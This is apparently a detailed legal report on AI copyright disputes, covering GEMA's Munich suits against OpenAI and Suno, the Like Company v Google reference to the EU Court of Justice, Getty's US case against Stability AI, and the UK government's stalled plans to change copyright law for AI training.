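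GEMA won an injunction, damages, and information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics. The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). HLC's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, reports that the injunction covers reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and lists the dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

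### Six songs in a music generator

GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates music from a short description. It concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Forever Young" and, again, "Atemlos". Suno did not dispute that it had trained its model on them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. It had obtained them by "stream-ripping" YouTube (saving streamed material as files), according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

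The chamber that had decided the OpenAI case largely ruled for GEMA on 31 July 2026. Conventus Law lists four acts that it prohibited:

- copying the compositions in the United States to train the model;
- reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model;
- communicating them to the public by offering the model;
- reproducing them and communicating them to the public through the generated music.

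On memorisation, the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter. These formats discard some detail and store numbers from which software rebuilds an approximation of the original. A JPEG of a photograph is still a copy even though some detail is missing. The comparison works for a song that the model can reproduce, but not for most works in the training data, which cannot be recovered from a model the way a picture can be decoded from a JPEG.

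The first prohibition is unusual because it concerns copying in another country. The court took jurisdiction over it under a German rule on where collecting societies can sue. It then applied American copyright law and rejected Suno's fair use defence, explaining the doctrine over about 30 pages. American courts do not have to follow its reading. Under German law, the mining exception again did not apply, and the court found that Suno lacked lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

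Suno must stop using the six works without consent, disclose how much it has used them and what revenue it has earned, and pay damages. The court has not yet set the amount, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. The judgment is not final, as CMS notes. Suno disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal, according to Interspace Music's *German Court Rules Against Suno in GEMA AI Copyright Case*.

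### News articles in Gemini's answers

The Munich court in the OpenAI case saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directives behind German copyright law, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). A court in Budapest did refer questions to the Court of Justice in a dispute between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites.

Like Company says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. The Budapest court asked four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

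Gemini can search the web for current information before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The text then comes from a live web page and need not be in the model's weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* argues that Gemini almost certainly retrieved an article published on 21 July 2023 this way, because the article appeared too late for the model to have been trained on it. The Court of Justice could therefore decide whether Gemini's answers infringe without deciding whether a model contains copies.

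On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to treat the training questions as inadmissible, according to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. Szpunar reasoned that nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

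The Advocate General still answered the training questions in case the Court chose to address them. In his view, training does involve reproducing works, but the mining exception generally permits it. Under the limits described in KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not take works from plainly illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect a machine-readable opt-out, such as an instruction in a website's robots.txt file. Szpunar cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

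Szpunar's view is more favourable to developers than the Munich rulings, but the two can be reconciled. He was describing the general rule for training, while the Munich court was dealing with works that the models had memorised. In Suno's case, the songs had been taken from YouTube despite its restrictions, which would be a problem under Szpunar's first limit too.

Szpunar stressed that publishers have no monopoly on news, so a chatbot's answers may repeat the facts in an article. Its use of the article can infringe if it accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting past a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. If such wording appears systematically in answers to relevant questions, the chatbot also generally infringes the publisher's right to control making the article available to the public.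 The provider is responsible if these uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them.

The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow such opinions. In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. If the judges accept Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they will not answer the training questions, and the Munich appeal court will have to decide GEMA's case against OpenAI without their guidance or refer its own questions to them.

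### Whether Munich and London disagree

The courts in the Suno and Getty Images cases had different evidence and applied different legal tests. The Freelance therefore overstated the conflict when it wrote that the Suno ruling "directly contradicted" the English one on whether a model copies its training works.

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Image generator | Language model | Music generator |
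| Place of training | Getty dropped its claim of UK training | Injunction covers storage in Germany, wherever training took place | United States |
| Position on storage | Getty accepted that the model stores none of its works | OpenAI denied storage, but the court found it | Suno denied any relevant use, but the court found storage |
| Evidence that the model reproduces the works | None for the claim that remained | Lyrics in answers to simple prompts | Songs recognisable in music from relatively simple prompts |
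| Legal question about the model | Is it an "infringing copy" under section 27 of the UK Act? | Does memorisation count as reproduction? | Does memorisation count as reproduction? |

The most important difference between the cases is factual. The Munich court found copies in the models because they had output particular songs. Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs, and agreed that the weights stored none. Getty would still have lost if the English judge had applied the Munich test to this evidence.

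GEMA had better evidence partly because of the type of model and the works it chose. The lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites, and repetition is the main cause of memorisation. Anyone can compare a model's answer with the lyrics word by word, while comparing two pictures requires some threshold of similarity. GEMA also needed evidence for only a few famous songs, while Getty wanted a ruling that would cover every copyright photograph used in training.

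It is unclear how the High Court would have ruled on GEMA's evidence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a reproduction of the work, and a model that can output a song's lyrics arguably contains one. Section 17 of the UK Act covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", which is about as broad as the EU directive's reference to reproduction "by any means and in any form".

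OpenAI could cite the High Court judge's statement that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", which resembles the argument it lost in Munich. But both sides agreed that the model she was describing stored none of the works, so she did not have to decide whether a pattern can be so exact that it amounts to a copy. No English judge has accepted that a model memorised a song and still held that it contained no copy. Such a ruling would conflict with the Munich decision.

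The two cases also differ in law. The Munich court applied the basic right to control reproduction directly to the model, whereas Getty relied on secondary infringement, which has its own definition of an infringing copy. A claimant with proof of memorisation could also argue that downloading the model makes a copy in the UK, which is primary infringement and requires no proof of knowledge.

The Suno ruling on US training is consistent with the territorial rule that defeated Getty, because the Munich court applied American law to copying in America. English courts can sometimes do this too. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), about replica *Star Wars* helmets, the UK Supreme Court allowed a claim for infringement of US copyright against a defendant based in England. Getty, however, sued in London under UK law and took its American claims to the American courts.

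The Munich court also went further than the London court on models that people use through a website, holding that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering its model. The London judge ruled out secondary infringement through DreamStudio, but Getty had dropped its argument about communication to the public, so a future claimant could still make that argument in the UK.

### The weight of EU rulings in the UK

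The Munich rulings do not bind English judges, who can adopt foreign reasoning if it persuades them. Decisions of the EU's Court of Justice used to bind them, but under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, UK courts do not have to follow those made after the end of 2020. They may still take them into account, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did with the 2022 ruling on cloud storage. The judgment in Like Company's case will have the same status.

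Earlier EU decisions still generally bind the High Court where they interpret rules that the UK has kept. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them, but rarely do. In *TuneIn v Warner* (2021), a dispute about internet radio, the Court of Appeal declined to depart from EU case law on communication to the public.

The reproduction right in UK law reflects an EU directive, so an English judge deciding whether a memorised photograph is a copy would have good reason to consider what the Court of Justice had said. EU rulings are likely to have less influence on the meaning of "infringing copy" in section 27, which is a domestic definition with no direct equivalent in the EU directives. Szpunar's view of the mining exception would also be of limited use to a commercial developer in the UK, where the exception covers only non-commercial research unless Parliament widens it.

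## Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI in the United States

Getty has also been suing Stability since February 2023 in the United States, where it alleges that the training took place. The American court can therefore decide whether copying photographs to train an image generator infringes copyright, which the London court never decided. So far, the American judge has ruled only on Getty's other claims.

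### From Delaware to California

Getty filed its first American complaint in the federal court in Delaware on 3 February 2023, 18 days after it began the English case. The complaint listed 7,216 photographs as examples of what Stability had copied, according to an online summary of the Delaware case.

The two sides then argued about whether the court could hear the case. An American court needs authority over each defendant, called personal jurisdiction, which usually depends on the defendant's links with the place where the court sits. Stability AI, Inc. is a Delaware holding company, while Stability AI Ltd, which develops the models, is British. Stability said that the Delaware court had no jurisdiction over the British company and could not hear the case without that company. If the court did not dismiss the case, Stability wanted it moved to the Northern District of California.

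To support its request for a transfer to California, Stability told the court that about 56 people in the United States had worked for the British company in 2023. More than a fifth of them lived in California, including some who had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Getty opposed the transfer at first, according to the Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025). On 14 August 2025, before the judge had ruled on Stability's request, Getty withdrew the Delaware case and sued in California. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) cites Stability's staffing figures to argue that the California court has jurisdiction.

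Getty had lost two and a half years by the time it refiled, eight days before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release. The date could matter because American law allows three years to bring a copyright claim. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued over the same model in July 2026. Stability argues that EVOX is too late because the model and LAION's lists were public by October 2022, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability would find it harder to make that argument against Getty.

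### The American claims

Getty now relies on 25,647 photographs with US copyright registrations, chosen from more than 12 million that it says Stability copied. It alleges that Stability took more Getty pictures from the websites of Getty's customers. The complaint covers newer models than the London case, including Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5.

| Claim in California | Nearest claim in London | Position after the ruling of April 2026 |
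|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Training and outputs claims, both dropped | Continues; Stability did not ask for its dismissal |
| False copyright management information | None | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Trade mark infringement | Trade mark infringement | Continues |
| False designation of origin | Passing off | Continues |
| Federal trade mark dilution | Harm to a well-known mark | Continues |
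| Unfair competition under California law | No direct equivalent, though it overlaps with passing off | Continues |
| Trade mark dilution under California law | Harm to a well-known mark | Continues |

Copyright management information identifies a work and its owner, such as through a credit line or a watermark. Getty says that a synthetic watermark is false copyright management information. It also accuses Stability of removing real watermarks from some of the pictures it copied, but does not make that a separate claim.

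In California, Getty has not repeated its London claim about importing the model, because it does not need that claim if it can prove copying in the United States. It has also not claimed database right, which has no US equivalent. Getty relies instead on ordinary copyright in its database, which it registered in November 2022.

Damages could be much larger than in London. A successful claimant can choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, without proving loss. For 25,647 photographs, the maximum would be about $3.8 billion. The maximum applies only to wilful infringement, and Getty would need to have registered each photograph in time. Stability's internal messages from June 2022, in which staff expected a "PR/legal fight", could be evidence of wilfulness.

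Getty also wants the court to order the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. Such an order could bind Stability, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### The ruling of April 2026

Stability asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss every claim except copyright infringement. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson allowed all but one of the challenged claims to proceed in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) includes copyright among the claims she found sufficient, but Stability had not challenged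 that claim.

Thompson dismissed only the claim about false copyright information. The statute requires a defendant to know that the information is false and to intend to cause, help or hide infringement. Getty Images (2026) accepted this in written answers to her questions. Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but not intent. Getty's own complaint attributed the watermarks to overfitting, which makes them an accident of training. They would also be an unlikely way to hide copying from Getty. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend the claim.

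On trade marks, Stability relied on *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision that stops people from using trade mark law to claim credit for the creative content of someone else's product. Thompson held that it did not apply, because Getty's complaint was that Stability had put Getty's name on Stability's own pictures. She thought it reasonable to assume that the distorted watermarks might confuse customers "to some extent", which was enough at this stage of the case. Getty's examples included two from the London trial, the girls hugging and the Japanese temple garden.

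Dilution law protects only famous marks, which in the Ninth Circuit (the western states whose appeals court binds Thompson) means household names. Getty cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its websites, 708,000 customers and eight registered marks. It did not say how many ordinary Americans recognise the name, but Thompson allowed the claim to proceed. Getty may find dilution easier to prove in the United States than in London, where it had no evidence that the watermarks had changed customers' economic behaviour. The American statute requires Getty to show only that dilution is likely, not that it caused economic injury.

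### Why the place of training is less of a problem

American copyright law is territorial too, so Getty must prove copying in the United States. Getty alleges that Stability stored the training data and trained the models there, with some of the training in Northern California. Stability argued throughout the London case that the training took place in American data centres, so it will struggle to deny it in the American case.

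Stability could still dispute who did the copying for the first version of Stable Diffusion, since CompVis researchers led that work. Getty alleges that Stability's own staff downloaded the pictures. In Getty Images and Stability AI's *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Getty warned the court that it might need evidence from developers in the UK and Germany. The argument about CompVis would not help Stability with v2.0 and later models, which it trained itself.

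Stability's main defence is instead that the copying was "fair use". Unlike the UK's specific exceptions, this defence is open-ended and can cover a commercial developer. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, a court weighs at least four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
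- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

### The two California rulings of June 2025

Two other judges in Thompson's district applied these factors to language models in June 2025. Both ruled that the training at issue was fair use, but their reasoning conflicts on the point that matters most to Getty.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train its Claude models on books and scan books it had bought, but could not lawfully keep a permanent library of pirated books. He ordered a trial over the pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and a judge has since given final approval, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. At the same rate, Getty's 25,647 photographs would be worth about $77 million.

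Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*, which 13 authors had brought. He stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta still faces claims over how it obtained books. The first trial, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

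Neither ruling binds Thompson. Getty's case also falls between the bought books and the pirated ones. Its pictures were on websites that anyone could visit, but Stability had not paid for them, and Getty's terms of use prohibited copying and automated data gathering.

### How the four factors apply to Getty's photographs

One factor in fair use is the purpose of the use. Stability calls its product "a transformative tool for human creativity, not a database of copies". Alsup and Chhabria both found the training of language models highly transformative, meaning that it gave the copied works a new purpose. Getty can answer that Stability sells subscriptions, and that people use the pictures as they would use stock photographs. A 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph, gives Getty some support. Warhol's foundation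 licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the court held that the purpose factor favoured the photographer because both pictures served to illustrate stories about Prince. But most Stable Diffusion pictures, unlike Warhol's portrait, do not come from one identifiable photograph.

The nature of the works probably matters least. Photographs are creative, which favours Getty, but these were already published, and many are news pictures that record facts. Some of Getty's photographers conceded in London that their pictures had little originality, and Stability will probably repeat that.

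Stability copied whole photographs with their captions, but this may not count heavily against it. Both June 2025 judges accepted that training required whole books and gave more weight to how little of the text reached users. Proof that Stable Diffusion can reproduce Getty's photographs would therefore help Getty. Its complaint cites a study by Nicholas Carlini's team, but that study found no copies of Getty's photographs. The watermarks show that something from Getty's pages reached users, but not that the photographs themselves did.

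The parties will probably fight hardest over the effect on the market. Getty alleges that some generated pictures closely resemble its own, but it abandoned that claim in London, and a few similar pictures would not show that it had lost much business.

Getty also says that Stability took for free what other companies pay for, since Getty has licensed millions of items for AI development. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. They found the reasoning circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law requires it to get permission. Getty can at least point to real customers and contracts, which makes its loss less hypothetical.

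Getty's best argument may be market dilution, the idea that large numbers of generated pictures reduce demand for the originals even if none of them copies a particular photograph. Chhabria thought this argument could often decide a case against an AI company. Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. *Getty Images refiles lawsuit v. Stability AI in ND California* (2025), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, notes that Getty first made the argument when it refiled in August 2025. That was less than two months after Chhabria's ruling.

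The argument suits stock photography better than novels. A customer who needs a picture of a man playing the drums may accept any drummer, but someone who wants a particular author's next book will not accept a substitute. The argument is weaker for Getty's news pictures, because a generated image of a football match cannot show what happened in it. So far Getty has cited an estimate that people had made more than 12.5 billion pictures with Stable Diffusion models by 2024, and Reddit users who said they had stopped buying stock photographs. Getty will also need sales figures and a way to separate Stability's effect from that of other image generators.

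### The appeal ruling against ROSS Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research start-up. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Getty can argue that, like Westlaw, it owns a large collection that a competitor used for training. Stability can respond that ROSS's tool searched for legal material, while Stable Diffusion makes new pictures. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

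Delaware is in the Third Circuit, so if Getty had kept its case there, the judge would have had to follow any applicable part of the Third Circuit's ruling. The California court can consider the ruling but does not have to follow it.

### The artists' case and the timetable

Another judge may decide before Thompson whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use. In *Andersen v Stability AI*, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the same district. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their original claims in October 2023, according to Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action*. In August 2024 he let their amended copyright case continue, including the theory that the model itself is an infringing copy. He considered Mostaque's boast of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a small file.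 For that ruling, Orrick assumed the artists' allegations were true, and he wrote that the nature of the claim against Stability "depends on how Stable Diffusion works", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the main hearing in that case to 29 September 2027 and said he did not expect to allow further delays, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing he will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial.

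Getty's case is now in the expert evidence stage. The court's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the two sides until 18 September 2026 to gather facts and until 19 October to try mediation. The first expert reports were due by 30 October, and replies from the opposing side's experts are due by 18 December. Requests to decide the case without a trial are due by 12 March 2027, and Thompson has set 13 July 2027 as the last day to hear them. A 14-day jury trial would begin on 18 January 2028.

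If both timetables hold, Thompson will hear the fair use arguments about 11 weeks before Orrick does. The court in the EVOX case could consider fair use before either of them. Stability has asked it to rule that training on the car photographs was fair use as a matter of law, and a hearing is listed for 11 January 2027. The request is ambitious this early in a case, because the effect on the market usually depends on evidence that neither side has yet produced.

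## The UK debate on changing copyright law for AI

The UK has no defence as flexible as American fair use, so a company that wants to train a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed photographs needs Parliament to change the law. Governments have considered such a change since 2022 but have not made one.

### Section 29A and the first plan to widen it

The UK's text and data mining exception is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Parliament added it in 2014 to let researchers use software to find patterns in large collections of text. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, and must acknowledge the source where practical. The exception does not cover a company that trains an image generator in order to sell access to it.

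It is less clear what happens when research becomes a product. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the journal publisher RELX asked ministers for guidance that a developer who trains a model under section 29A must license the works used to train it before commercialising it. The problem could arise in the UK with a model like Stable Diffusion, which began as university research before Stability sold access to it.

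In June 2022 the Conservative government announced a much wider exception, which would have covered data mining for any purpose and given copyright owners no way to opt out. It dropped the plan early in 2023 after the creative industries objected.

### The four options of December 2024

The Labour government returned to the subject with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government set out four options and said it preferred option 3.

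| Option | What it would mean for AI training in the UK | Share of respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Developers need a licence unless an existing exception applies | 10% |
| 1. Stronger copyright | Developers need a licence in all cases, with measures to help owners enforce their rights | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Developers may copy any work to which they have lawful access | Lowest of the four |
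| 3. Exception with opt-out | As option 2, unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read | 3% |

Most of the 11,520 responses the government received came from the creative industries, and many people had copied or adapted template letters. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of public opinion, but both creators and several large AI developers opposed option 3.

Creators said that opting out would be a heavy burden for individuals and impossible for anyone with a large body of work. Photographers have a particular difficulty because their pictures appear on other people's websites. Even if Getty blocked data-gathering software from its own site, the software might still find the same picture on a newspaper's site. Copyright owners therefore wanted an opt-out to follow the work wherever it appeared. OpenAI objected that developers would then have to recheck their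 data before each new training run, remove any newly reserved works, and retrain.

Some developers also thought that a workable opt-out would defeat the purpose of the exception, because a company would still need licences for most of what it wanted if most owners opted out. If few owners managed to opt out, the result would be close to option 2, with developers using most online work for free. The UK government accepted that it could not predict which would happen.

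### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, peers used a data bill going through Parliament to press for rules on AI. Their amendments would have made developers disclose their training material and extended UK copyright rules to models trained overseas. Under one amendment, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would have enforced the rules. Baroness Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords without a party, led the campaign. The Lords voted for versions of these amendments several times, but the government used its Commons majority to remove them.

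The bill became law without them on 19 June 2025, while Getty's case was at trial. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the reporting duty in the final Act as part of a compromise. Section 136 gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. They had to consider the four options and any alternatives they thought appropriate. Section 135 required an economic assessment, and section 137 required a statement of progress. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025.

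Campaigners obtained a deadline for a report but no duty of disclosure. In 2024, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Music, an informal group of MPs and peers, had already called for an AI law that would protect creators, with rules on labelling and record-keeping.

### What each side took from the Getty ruling

The consultation closed eight months before the High Court ruled on Getty's claim, and respondents understood the law on imported models differently. The Publishers' Association thought the law already favoured copyright owners. It argued that if a developer trained a model abroad on works protected in the UK, making the model available in the UK "amounts to copyright infringement". The Alliance for IP wanted the Intellectual Property Office to issue a formal notice explaining the law on imported copies.

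The ruling went against the Publishers' Association's reading of the law. A notice based on the judgment would have to state that importing a model does not infringe photographers' copyright unless the model has at some point contained a copy of their work. Organisations that had asked ministers to enforce existing law therefore have a stronger reason to ask for new legislation. The News Media Association had already urged the government to "explicitly expand" the copyright framework to every generative model linked to the UK.

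In a press release after the judgment, Getty said that "even well-resourced companies such as Getty Images face significant challenges" without transparency requirements. It said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one developer and would have to continue in another country. It urged governments, including the UK's, to adopt stronger transparency rules. The UK government quoted the press release in its report.

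The ruling reduced AI developers' need for new legislation. Stability's general counsel, Christian Dowell, said it resolved the case's central copyright concerns. During the consultation, the IP Federation, which represents innovative companies, had asked ministers not to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, and the judgment left such models largely outside that law. Some uncertainty remains because the judge did not decide how the law applies to a model that has memorised a photograph, and Getty appealed.

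Ministers also treated the ruling as clarifying the law. They said the courts should consider the question properly, and that meanwhile "the law as interpreted in the Getty Images case will continue to apply". Their account of the judgment is a little imprecise, however. They wrote that the judge found Stable Diffusion did not "retain" copies, which suggests she settled a dispute, but Getty had conceded the point.

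If ministers wait for the appeal, the court can settle what Parliament meant by "infringing copy" in 1988, but not whether that rule is a good one for AI.

### Two reports in March 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported first, publishing *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March after an inquiry in which it heard 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). During the inquiry, members asked ministers whether they would follow Australia and rule out a broad new exception, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

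The committee saw the problem as widespread unlicensed use of protected works and a lack of openness about training data, rather than outdated UK copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). It wanted the government to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and adopt what Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) calls a "licensing-first" approach. Under its proposals, developers would have to disclose more than the summaries the EU requires. The committee also doubted the technology industry's case for an exception and called weakening copyright at the expense of the creative industries a "poor bet" (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026)).

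The government published its own report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. It said that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". In a ministerial statement that day, the government went further and said that it "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). That is still weaker than what the Lords committee wanted, because the government could return to an option it no longer prefers. The British Copyright Council's policy director had said that ministers "must decisively rule out any copyright exception" (British Copyright Council's *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*).

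Ministers also declined to adopt the broad exception "at this time", to amend the law on models trained abroad, or to create a new regulator. They kept open a narrower exception for scientific research or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. They said it could exclude models whose output competes with the original works, in which case it would not help a company like Stability. Fairhurst concluded that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in litigation, the economy and other countries.

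The economic assessment helps explain the delay. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option because the evidence was too uncertain. It instead gave the size of each industry, with the creative industries contributing £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion.

These figures overlap, though they are often set against each other. About £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. The assessment also cites an estimate that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030. That estimate covers the possible benefit of AI as a whole, and nobody has shown how much of it depends on copyright law.

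Officials knew of no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, being trained in a UK data centre, although people in the UK help to develop such models. This finding bears directly on Getty's abandoned claim. If training stays abroad, requiring licences only for copying in the UK will bring photographers little money from the largest developers. An exception limited to copying in the UK would also change little unless it persuaded those companies to move, and they also consider energy costs, computing capacity and other factors when choosing locations.

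### From March to October 2026

The ministerial statement promised four pieces of work:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance;
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data;
- a working group on licensing for independent creators and small creative organisations.

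None of these would change the rule that Getty lost on. The government's 15 May reply to the Lords committee largely repeated what it had said in March, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. It confirmed that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation (Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026)). Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, welcomed the retreat from the opt-out but said the government now had to create the conditions for a licensing market (WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)). In August, she appealed on behalf of musicians in an article for Rolling Stone UK (Keeley (2026), *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*).

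That month the government also had to respond to a petition with more than 10,000 signatures. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. The government replied on 27 August that its review would consider this, and that any requirement would have to be useful in practice, workable and proportionate.

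By autumn it was unclear which department was in charge. The reply to the petition came from the business and science department. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote from the Cabinet Office in September (Narayan (2026)), while the minister for creative industries worked in the culture department. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked the creative industries minister which department was responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin, and whether the autumn report on labelling was still on schedule. She asked for answers by 30 October.

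### Disclosing training data

More than 90% of respondents to the consultation's question on disclosure agreed that developers should reveal the sources of their training material, but they disagreed about the details. Technology companies favoured voluntary, general summaries, while the News Media Association wanted file names, identifiers and the name of the publisher each item was taken from.

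Under a compromise put forward in the consultation, developers would publish a list of the datasets they had used, and a copyright owner who suspected a specific breach could request details of individual works. These requests might work like subject access requests, which let people ask a company what personal data it holds about them.

The EU and California already require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's template covers the main public datasets and the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that a developer used. For Stable Diffusion, such a summary would probably have named the LAION-5B dataset. A photographer would still have had to search LAION-5B for her picture herself, and finding it there would not prove that the developer had trained on it.

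Records of the individual pictures used in training could have helped Getty in January 2025, when the judge rejected its representative claim. The court could at least have used them to identify the members of the group the claim was meant to represent.

Developers object mainly to the cost of this detail. A web page may contain several works with different owners and no reliable information about any of them. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that automated disclosure would make mistakes and need manual checks that small companies cannot afford. Hugging Face, the site that distributed Stable Diffusion's weights, said in its own response that documentation need not be an undue burden with the right tools. However, its experience is with documenting datasets, and identifying every copyright owner within them is harder.

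A more serious objection in Getty's case is that a list of works would not have shown where they were copied. Disclosure rules would also have to cover where the developer stored and processed the data, and that might have been in the United States. Transparency makes a right easier to enforce, but it cannot make lawful conduct abroad an infringement in the UK.

### Models trained abroad and sold in the UK

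The most direct response to the ruling would be to apply UK rules to any model that reaches UK users, wherever its developer trained it. Parliament could do this in two ways, which would affect a company like Stability differently.

Parliament could amend the definition of an infringing copy in section 27, so that a model counts as one if training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the section already means this. The change would cover downloads of SD XL, but it would not obviously cover DreamStudio, because the judge held that a model running on a foreign server is never imported. Developers could then avoid the new rule by keeping their models on servers abroad.

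The alternative is to make UK requirements a condition of market access, as with the safety rules for medicines and cars. A company could not offer a model in the UK, by download or through a website, unless it met them. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act work this way. Many copyright owners preferred this approach to changing copyright law, partly because it would stop developers from avoiding UK licensing by relying on another country's exceptions.

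Ministers mainly object that developers might delay their models, remove features or leave the UK market. A company that has trained on billions of works in the United States cannot easily license them all afterwards, and training a separate model for British customers might cost more than those customers would bring in. British businesses that adapt foreign models would then suffer much of the harm. A quarter of UK firms were using some form of AI by January 2026, up from 16% a year earlier.

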